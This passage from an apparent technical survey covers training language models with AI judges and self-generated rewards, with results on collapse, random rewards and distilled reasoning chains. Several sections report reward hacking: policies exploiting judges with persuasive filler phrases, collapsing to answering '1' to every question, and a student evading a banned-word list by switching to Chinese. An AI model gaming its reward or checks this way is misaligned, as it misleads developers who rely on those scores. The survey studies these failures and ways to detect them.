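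The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. The team then used both kinds of judge to train policies. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the update made the chosen story more likely relative to the other. The reference model then compared stories from the trained policies, and the team used its choices to compute Elo ratings, as used in chess.

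In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak. The average difference across all eight was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two contests in three. Within a single judge's training, a version that scored 79.2% on the fixed test also trained a better policy than a later version that scored 82.3%.

A fixed test contains stories that people wrote, while a judge used in training has to compare stories from a policy that changes in response to its verdicts. High accuracy on the test therefore doesn't guarantee good judgement in training. Raychev and colleagues did not establish what caused the reversal. The two kinds of judge differed in how they were trained as well as in whether they reasoned. The reference model also answers at once, so it may favour the same stories as the judges that do the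 same. A different model compared 80 sampled pairs of stories and chose the one from the answer-at-once side in 42, close to an even split. No people rated the stories. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line.

The judge's size had a clearer effect. Among judges that answered immediately, larger ones, up to 14 billion parameters, trained better 4-billion-parameter policies, so using a judge larger than the policy still helped.

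A larger judge may be less necessary if the developer uses a small judge's internal activations instead of its written verdicts. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on GPT-4o's verdicts to decide, from a 1.7-billion-parameter model's activations, whether an answer met a criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o on science rubrics, while the small model's written verdicts scored 0.443. The activations evidently contained information about the answers that the written verdicts didn't convey. Training a policy with the classifier raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised it to 0.594, and that judge took more than ten times as long. The classifier is limited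 by the quality of GPT-4o's labels, which matched human decisions about 91% of the time in an audit of 600.

### Can judges keep pace with the models they train?

Critics of AI feedback argue that it compounds its own errors. Training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly rewards, and if the policy also serves as the next judge, its scores repeat the mistake. A measurement by Gupta and Joshi supports this concern. As the models writing the answers became stronger, a judge without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong answers to 17%.

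Suppose the stronger model also gets 80% of answers right instead of 60%, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from either model. About 81% of accepted answers are correct for both models, so a developer checking a sample of them would notice no change. But the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers has dropped from 0.58 to 0.07, so the judge's scores provide almost no further training signal. Adding judges helps less than one would hope. By one estimate in the same survey, nine leading models make such similar mistakes that together they count for about two independent votes.

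The opposing view is that judges improve too. Bai and colleagues were hopeful about AI supervision only if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises and the supervisor keeps to its intended goals. The results with GPT-OSS-120B fit this view, since the share of credits given wrongly stayed level over a full training run. Debate uses the policy's own growing ability to find faults, and the repair for near-empty answers shows that a known weakness can be easy to remove.

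Present evidence suggests that a judge much stronger than the policy can keep reward hacking from increasing throughout a training run, while a weak judge without help cannot. This is a problem for a leading company training its best model, because no stronger judge exists. The experiments described here used an answer key or better models to detect hacking, and the company has neither for open-ended work. People can still grade samples, but model judges were meant to avoid that cost.

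Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as training succeeds. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, even though the judge's scores kept rising. A developer could stop training when the gap stops narrowing. But the gap only measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect that the rubric leaves out something important.

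## Letting a model grade its own answers

A developer who has neither an answer key nor a stronger judge can still use the model being trained to score its own answers, rewarding it for matching its own most common answer or for being confident. This works at first, because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt. If training goes on long enough, the reward tends to keep rising while accuracy falls, and some models end up giving the same answer to every question. Researchers dispute whether the early gains reflect new ability.

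### Rewarding agreement or confidence

In majority-vote training, the model writes n attempts at a problem, and the most common final answer takes the place of the reference answer. The reward for an attempt y is

r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, otherwise 0

Suppose eight attempts at the pens problem end in 8, 8, 8, 8, 24, 24, 6 and 2. The four that end in 8 score 1 and the rest score 0, the same scores an answer checker would give. But if five attempts had ended in 24, training would have reinforced those five and made any attempt ending in 8 less likely.

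A confidence reward uses the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. One version averages their logarithms:

r(y) = (1/T) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to T

Here x is the problem, T is the number of tokens in the attempt and yₜ is the token at position t. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give an average log-probability of −0.34, while three at 0.95 give −0.05, so training favours the second attempt. A confidence reward can score any text, whereas voting requires a short answer that a program can extract and count.

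### Sharpening

Both rewards push the model towards what it already prefers, an effect called sharpening. Suppose training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy that does this best has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the favoured answer's probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) and every other answer's by 1. With β at 0.5 the multiplier is e², or about 7.39. An answer that starts at 0.40 becomes 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.60), or 0.83. The next round starts from there.

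| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured answer | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| All other answers | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The reward rises by the same amount whichever answer is right. Accuracy on this problem rises from 40% to 97% if the favoured answer is right, but falls from 35% to 2% if the second answer is right.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that repeated rounds of training push the probability of the model's favoured answer to 1, provided that the favourite stays the same and each update raises its probability. In practice, each update moves the probability only part of the way. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. On 22 problems, training strengthened the model's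 initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

If a model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, a majority vote over more attempts won't correct it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes votes that miss the model's most likely answer by chance from cases where that answer is itself wrong, and shows that extra attempts reduce only the chance error. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote picks the wrong answer 68% of the time with 5 attempts, 79% with 15 and 98% with 101, yet the larger vote looks more reliable because its result hardly varies.

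### From early gains to a single answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 attempts per problem. They trained on three sets of problems and tested on two recent years of AIME and on AMC, another American competition. With 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems, the model's best score essentially matched that of a model trained on true answers. With each of the three training sets, its peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy.

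The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell. By step 1,200 the model was responding to every question with a few unrelated tokens followed by the answer 1. Every attempt then gets full marks, because 1 is the majority answer when all attempts end in 1.

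*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of 2 because a correctly formatted answer earns a separate point, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. About 2.4% of the problems have the answer 1, so the collapsed model was right only by coincidence.

Ye and colleagues blame the collapse on a shortcut: making a popular answer more probable is easier than improving the reasoning before it. They therefore update the model on the reasoning tokens but not the answer tokens, and reward each answer with its share of the vote instead of a 1 or 0. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose from 53.0% to 64.4% and ended at 63.7%. When a step scorer graded the reasoning instead, accuracy in all three runs fell to 2.2% or lower within about 40 training steps. The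 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several other safeguards for voting, including one that intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Confidence rewards fail in other ways. He et al. compared five rewards on the same model and found that the details of the formula determined what the model exploited. Multiplying the token probabilities favours short answers, just as multiplying step scores does, and the model's answers became too brief. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead removes that advantage but rewards repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict, and the model padded its answers with repeated text. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with "self-certainty", which measures how far each next-token distribution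 is from uniform. Ye et al. tested a confidence reward on writing tasks and found that it led a model to answer nearly every request with three dots.

### What sets the time of collapse

He et al. conclude that the starting model determines when training collapses. A Llama base model with 8 billion parameters collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains received the correct score on more than 80% of its attempts throughout the run. Larger models did not always last longer, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

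In their own tests, settings also affected how soon training collapsed. With 32 attempts per problem, the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it lasted up to 220. With 8 or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the data. Splitting each batch into many tiny updates caused collapse within 20 steps, because the model soon differed from the version that had produced the votes. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even the most stable combination of settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

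The time of collapse may predict how much a model will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more, and finding the collapse point took less than a fifth as many tokens as the full training. He et al. say that this test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of scores agree with the true ones, and computing that requires an answer key.

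Training is less likely to collapse when the set of problems is small. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. They argue that a model can settle on a separate answer for each of 32 problems through small, local changes, but with a stream of new problems it is rewarded for finding one rule that works on all of them, such as always answering 1. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Shafayat and colleagues point out that once all the attempts at a small set of problems agree, the model has nothing left to learn from.

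This makes self-rewarding better suited to test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the questions it has to answer, without giving it the answers. He and colleagues trained a model this way on 40 AMC problems, and its accuracy rose and held steady on both those problems and AIME. Even in a run with 32 problems where almost every initial majority answer was wrong, the model improved on both AMC and AIME.

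Shafayat and colleagues found two ways to reduce the risk of collapse on larger training sets. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO prevented collapse for three full passes. This worked even when they chose the problems by how strongly the votes agreed, which requires no answer key. Taking the votes once from the starting model, rather than repeatedly from the changing policy, also kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The policy then can't change its own labels, though it can still learn the starting model's mistakes.

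### Asking the model whether it was right

A model can also read its own solution and judge whether it is correct. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player must reach a target using each given number once. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. The generation–verification gap is large because checking an expression takes one calculation, which is much easier than finding one.

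He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles. Around step 200, the models' verdicts on their own answers became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. The verdicts then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. An instruction-tuned version started above 60% and passed 80%. The untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two checking prompts. The researchers present this as preliminary evidence that self-verification can avoid the usual collapse.

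It did not escape on ordinary word problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K, the grade-school problems, and asked the model about each of its solutions, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was

r(x, y) = log P( "Yes" | problem, solution, question )

Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, closely tracking that of a model trained with true answers. When Rentschler and Roberts kept training, the reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed as the solutions filled with repeated answers and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Policies can exploit a separate judge in much the same way. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

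For a fraction of the training problems, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt before asking the model for its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable throughout when 10% of the prompts included the correct answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did.

The size of the reward may explain why so few known answers were enough, although Rentschler and Roberts did not test this. Persuasive wording that raises the chance of "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.99 adds about 0.7 to the reward. If the model can see the true answer, a wrong solution might get a "Yes" with a probability of 0.001 and score about 6.9 below a right one. Their method doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a problem with a known answer can move the policy about ten times as far as one without. It is unknown whether 1% would be enough on harder subjects.

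The two experiments probably differ because the generation–verification gap is much smaller for word problems, where a model that checks its answer can easily repeat its mistake. Or the Countdown runs may have ended too early to show a collapse.

### Random rewards

Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding ability, because the model already gave the right answer some of the time. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some deliberately useless, to find out how much information a reward has to carry. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where the model scored 49.4% before this training.

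| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin flip for each attempt) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Majority-vote rewards beat random rewards by less than 6 points. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model for their main experiments, so some of their early gains may not have come from the votes. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

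Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clip in GRPO, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, but a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Random updates therefore favour habits that the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often reasons in Python code without running it. Its solutions were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it, and training with useless rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to more than 90%.

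That habit can't account for the whole gain. If 65% of solutions use code, those two accuracies give 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0, or 49.4%, which is the model's starting score. At 90% code they give 57.6%, and at 100% they give 60.9%. A shift towards code therefore explains at most 11.5 of the 21.4 points, if the accuracy of each kind of solution stayed the same.

Memorised test questions may explain some of the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs in the model's internal activations that training with random rewards brings out memorised answers, and found the same contamination in Qwen3-8B.

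Others doubt that the gain was large. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with the official chat template than without it, and that training mostly brought the score back to the level without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

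None of these accounts is complete. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and saw gains in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports an experiment in which two checkpoints of OLMo-2 were each trained 16 times on the same attempts with the same random rewards. One improved more than the other, and luck in the rewards can't explain the difference because the rewards were identical. A Qwen model's gain on an old benchmark after self-rewarded training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

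### Success over many attempts

Another test, called pass@k, gives the model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. The score should rise if training adds ability, but sharpening alone should leave it level or lower it. In the earlier example, a right answer with a probability of 0.35 appears at least once in 16 attempts 99.9% of the time. After two rounds of sharpening towards the wrong answer, that falls to 22%.

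Ye and colleagues report both measures for three models on five sets of mathematics problems. The averages below use one attempt, or 4 to 16 attempts depending on the set.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.7% | 56.8% |
| | Majority vote | 43.1% | 61.5% |
| | True answers | 48.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 27.3% | 49.6% |
| | Majority vote | 34.9% | 52.5% |
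| | True answers | 38.7% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 27.6% | 46.3% |
| | Majority vote | 31.4% | 42.2% |
| | True answers | 32.0% | 45.5% |

For the Llama model, both kinds of training raised the single-attempt score and lowered the score over several attempts, as expected from sharpening. The Qwen models improved on both measures, but much more on single attempts. These results are inconclusive, because 16 attempts may miss answers that an untrained model rarely gives, and the Qwen models may have seen some of the problems before. On three competitions held after Qwen2.5-7B's release, the version trained on true answers solved 15.2% of problems within 16 attempts, while the version trained on majority votes solved 6.5%.

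There is evidence that self-rewarded training does more than sharpen the model's answers to each problem separately. He et al. report that after test-time training with majority votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 68.1% of single attempts, while a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the starting model was right only 50.8% of the time. If training had only made the model give its most common answer every time, it could not have scored above 50.8%. The contamination of that model weakens this result too.

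Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update sums the contributions of many problems, and in their measurements less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own contribution. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether they all push the model in the same direction. At the start of training, they push in different directions and largely cancel out, while the correct votes share a direction and add up. In the first batch of 256 problems for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the majority answer was wrong on 76, but the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those.

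They tested the explanation by corrupting true labels. Flipping 20% of the labels at random did not change the expected direction of the update. Flipping 20% by a single rule, which favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones, reduced the match with the correct direction from 1 to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the update pointed away from the correct direction.

The benefit also extended to problems outside the training set. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 training steps, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, but training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. Early in training, the two versions solved about the same share of the hard problems within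 64 attempts (86.2% and 85.5%), so training with true answers did better because it made right answers more common.

This account fits the later collapse, although Wilson and colleagues did not train long enough to study the collapse. A model that always answers 1 makes the same mistake on every problem, so its errors no longer cancel. The results suggest that self-rewarded training can spread a skill from problems where the model is usually right to similar ones where it is usually wrong. They don't show it producing a skill the starting model lacked.

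A model can solve a problem it has failed eight times without having improved. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and further attempts would eventually produce a success without any training. This may explain some of the gains reported by Ye and colleagues, who followed 3,795 problems that their model had failed in all of its first eight attempts. With their modified method, the model eventually solved about 65% of them at least once.

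### When to stop

Four measurements, logged throughout training, reveal most of the failures described here.

| Measurement | While training helps | As it collapses | Needs true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises gradually | Jumps towards its maximum | No |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | Rises | Falls | Yes |
| Variety of answers across different problems | Stays wide | Shrinks towards one answer | No |
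| Divergence from the starting model | Grows slowly | Jumps | No |

Shafayat and colleagues saw the reward and the divergence jump just as accuracy began to fall. The variety of answers has to be measured across problems, because attempts at a single problem also converge when the model is learning the right answer. These signs can reveal a model that gives every question the same answer, but they are much less useful for detecting a gradual decline, in which the model grows more confident in a different wrong answer on each problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be detected without outside information.

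The stopping rule therefore needs some true labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on their other mathematics tests was also close to its best at that step. With one attempt per problem, an accuracy of 40% on a sample this small has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the rule can miss small declines. Averaging several attempts per problem reduces part of that error. A developer could instead show those labels to the model during training, as Rentschler and Roberts did, but would then need a separate set to decide when to stop.

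## What a student model learns from reasoning chains

A teacher's reasoning chains can teach a student model something new, whereas a model that grades its own answers mostly reinforces what it already does. For example, training on R1's chains improved a smaller Qwen model far more than reinforcement learning on the smaller model's own attempts did. The student learns to copy everything in the chains, from the arithmetic to the word "wait", because supervised fine-tuning gives every token the same weight. To find out which parts of the chains improve the student, researchers corrupt some parts and train on the altered chains.

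### Four things a chain can teach

A student model could learn several things from this chain for the pens problem: "Twelve pens are four lots of three. 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. Wait, three is the number of pens in a lot, and a lot costs 2 dollars. 4 × 2 = 8."

| What the student could learn | Where it appears in the chain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and calculations | 4 × 2 = 8 | Replace the digits with random ones |
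| The order and connection of steps | The correction follows the mistake it corrects | Shuffle the steps |
| Habits such as checking and backtracking | Noticing that 3 is not a price, and trying again | Cut the mistake and the correction, so that the chain goes straight to 8 |
| Wording | "Wait" | Delete the word but keep the correction |

To tell these apart, a researcher can train copies of one student on the intact chains and on each damaged version, using the same number of examples, and test them all on new problems. The share of the gain that survives the damage is

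share kept = (damaged − untrained) / (intact − untrained)

If a student scores 50% before training, 70% after training on intact chains, and 65% after training on chains with random digits, then the chains with random digits produce 75% of the gain that intact chains do.

In practice the four overlap. Shuffling steps may put "Wait" before the mistake it refers to, which disrupts both the habit and the order. Removing steps also shortens the chain. A student that can already multiply may learn from a chain with incorrect arithmetic because it doesn't need to learn arithmetic from it.

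### Damaging the content or the order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, ran most of these tests at Berkeley. They started with 4,618 correctly answered chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on versions of these chains with varying damage and averaged its scores on four sets of mathematics problems: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

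| Training chains | Average accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 54.2% | |
| Intact, with correct answers | 66.3% | 100% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% | 73% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% | 83% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | 64% |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | None |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% | 72% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% | 67% |
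| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% | None |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | None |

The paper's table lists the untrained student's average as 56.7%, but the four scores beside it average 54.2%, the figure the paper uses elsewhere. Measured against 54.2%, the student trained on fully shuffled chains scores slightly above the untrained student instead of slightly below it.

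Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. "Minimal" is too strong, since the student lost about a quarter of its gain when trained on chains with wrong answers and about a third when 70% of the digits were randomised. But some of these losses may be due to chance. Three of the 30 AIME problems account for most of the drop from wrong answers. The student also did worse when the researchers removed a fifth of the "wait"-type words (62.3%) than when they removed half (65.9%), which is hard to explain except as noise.

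Chains with random digits keep more correct content than the percentages suggest, although they look like the best evidence that content doesn't matter. Li and colleagues replaced each chosen digit with a random one from 0 to 9, which matches the original a tenth of the time. With 70% of digits chosen, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so a student can learn that the right digit is the most likely one. With every digit chosen, all ten are equally likely, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. Random errors therefore do limited harm while the right digit remains the most common, and the same reasoning applies to random mistakes by an answer checker. A consistent error, such as adding 1 to every product, might do much more harm, but Li and colleagues didn't test one. Chains with wrong answers also keep a good deal of sound content, because a chain can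 go wrong in one line after fifty good ones.

To disrupt the order of the reasoning, the researchers used a Llama model to split each chain into steps at points of self-checking, backtracking or other breaks. They changed only the chain, not the written solution that followed it. A student model trained on fully shuffled chains averaged 18,054 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,088 for one trained on intact chains. It also used more words like "wait". More than 92% of its answers began with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

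Deleting 67% of the steps had a similar effect. The student used "wait"-type words 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, yet its accuracy fell just below the untrained level. Shorter training chains may explain part of that result, since the student's answers were also shorter than those of a student trained on intact chains. Replacing steps with ones from other problems did the most damage of the three changes, and length is a much weaker explanation there because the replacement preserves the length of the training chains. The resulting student would write "Case 2" without a "Case 1", or refer to a different approach without having given an earlier one.

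These results are evidence against the claim that students learn only a style, since students that picked up the phrases and the length without the connections gained little or nothing. They also suggest that the student learned to connect steps it could mostly take already, and learned little new mathematics. Consistent with this, training fewer than 5% of the student's parameters worked about as well as training all of them. On OlympiadBench, a student trained on 17,000 of R1's chains did about as well as the same model before that training when a checker picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of those problems even with eight attempts, and it gained very little from the chains.

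Long chains were essential, though. After training on a similar number of short worked solutions, the same Qwen model averaged 43.8%, about ten points below its score before that training.

### Habits and the words for them

A student trained on text without "wait" can still learn other ways to backtrack. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead banned such words while an already trained student was writing. They had trained the student, Qwen2.5-32B, on R1's responses to 920 past AIME problems, including the roughly 15% of responses with wrong answers. It scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Other teams had trained three models from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, on thousands of problems, and the best of these scored 50.6%.

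When the researchers stopped the student from writing "wait", "maybe", "but", "alternatively" and similar words, its AIME score fell to 50.3%. On the easier MATH-500 it lost only 2.1 points. By GPT-4o's count, the student tried a different approach 4.4 times per AIME answer, down from 7.9, and questioned its own work 4.6 times, down from 7.6. In one example, the student got around the ban by writing "but wait, we may have missed some cases" in Chinese.

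The habit therefore persisted without its usual words, though in weaker form. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the ban itself, which covered words as ordinary as "but" and "me". Together with the Berkeley result, this suggests that a student can learn to check its work without ever seeing "wait" in training, but that one who has learned to check with "wait" depends partly on the word.

### Imitating the style on purpose

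Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to give a student the style of a reasoning model without using one as the teacher. They studied 17,000 successful chains and sorted the phrases that mark a change of direction into four kinds: noticing a mistake ("Wait"), checking ("Let me check"), trying something else ("What if") and drawing ideas together ("Now I see how"). Almost all the chains (96.1%) contained at least three of the four kinds. The researchers then described this pattern in a prompt and had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write chains that followed it.

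In one experiment, students with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters were trained on about 18,000 of GPT-4o's imitations of reasoning chains, and other copies were trained on the same number of R1's chains. Both kinds of training improved the students' scores on mathematics and science questions. Students trained on the imitations did nearly as well as those trained on R1's chains, and sometimes just as well. Ministral 8B more than tripled its AIME score with either. Students also improved when trained on imitations altered to end in wrong answers.

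Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns, but they also prompted GPT-4o to test intermediate results, weigh alternatives and backtrack. For the main comparison, they kept only chains with correct answers. The students could have learned those habits as well as the phrases. The Berkeley experiments better separate the habits from the phrases, because shuffling keeps the phrases but breaks the connections. Most of the gain disappeared after shuffling. Lippmann and Yang's study is still useful to developers because it shows that a teacher need not be a reasoning model if the prompt describes how a reasoning model works.

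### Chains that belong to other problems

At Arizona State University, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, cut the connection between the chain and the problem altogether. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a route through a 30 × 30 maze. The chains came from A*, a standard search algorithm. Among the cells it could visit next, A* always picks the one with the lowest value of

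f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal with the walls ignored. Each chain lists the cells in the order in which A* adds and visits them. A program can replay such a chain and find the first illegal move, which nobody can do reliably for pages of ordinary language.

The researchers trained some models on correct chains, each followed by the correct route. For a second group, they swapped the chains among the mazes, so that each maze came with an orderly search of a different maze, followed by the correct route for the original maze. They trained a third group on routes alone. They later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using chains written in English. All the models in this table were trained on mazes of the first type, with 500,000 examples for the small models and 50,000 for Qwen3-8B.

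| Test mazes | Small model: route only | Small model: correct chains | Small model: swapped chains | Qwen3-8B: route only | Qwen3-8B: correct chains | Qwen3-8B: swapped chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (no loops, as in training) | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal (short dead ends) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first (long corridors) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
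| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer (random walls) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

The small models did about as well when trained on swapped chains as on correct ones, and far better than when trained without chains. In a second set of small models, trained on mazes with random walls, those trained on swapped chains scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for those trained on correct chains. Repeating those runs with different random starting points gave similar results. The models trained on swapped chains never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given.

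Even the models trained on correct chains sometimes found a correct route after an invalid search. Reinforcement learning on the final route then made this more common in the random-wall models. It raised their accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a valid chain fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results don't contradict the Berkeley ones, because a swapped chain is still an orderly search and a shuffled one isn't. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the chains, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped chains approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Perhaps a student trained entirely on swapped chains learns to ignore the chain when it writes the route, while a student trained on a mixture doesn't learn when to use it.

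That leaves the puzzle of why chains worth ignoring should help at all. The researchers speculate that the extra text works like an addition to the prompt that happens to make the right answer more likely, whether or not a person can make sense of it. In their notation, an addition PA to a task T is useful if

P( model solves T given T + PA ) > P( model solves T given T )

and nothing in this condition requires PA to mean anything.

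The table's results for Qwen3-8B seem to differ from the findings that Valmeekam and colleagues say largely hold for this model. Training on swapped chains and training on routes alone both beat the untrained model, which solved only 1.3% of the first type of maze. But routes alone beat swapped chains on four of the five types, and correct chains beat swapped chains on all five. On mazes with long corridors, correct chains scored 21 points higher than routes alone, while swapped chains scored almost two points lower.

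The researchers caution that Qwen3-8B may have been trained on mazes before, which would explain its high score with routes alone. Its pretraining probably matters in another way too. The small models started with no learned meanings for the 944 tokens in their vocabulary, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been trained on a vast amount of text in which each sentence bears on the one before, so an irrelevant chain goes against what it has learned. The small maze models show that a chain can help without being relevant to the problem, but they are weak evidence that the chains of large models help in that way.

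### The dispute over the word "reasoning"

In *Position*, a paper from the same group, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to call this text "intermediate tokens" instead of "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that it improves answers and that parts of it may make sense to a reader. But they doubt that the answer follows logically from the prompt and the chain, and their main evidence is the maze experiments. They add that training with an answer checker doesn't reward a chain for being valid, so there is little reason to expect validity to improve. They also object to treating words such as "aha" as signs of insight, because a person who says "aha" has had a change of mind, while a model that writes it has only added a token to its input.

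They care about the word because people trust text that looks like thinking. In one of the group's studies, people were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw a chain or its summary beside it than when they saw the answer alone. In another, training on R1's long chains produced more accurate student models than training on tidier chains, although people found R1's chains the hardest to follow. Human raters choosing the training data by readability would have picked the less useful chains.

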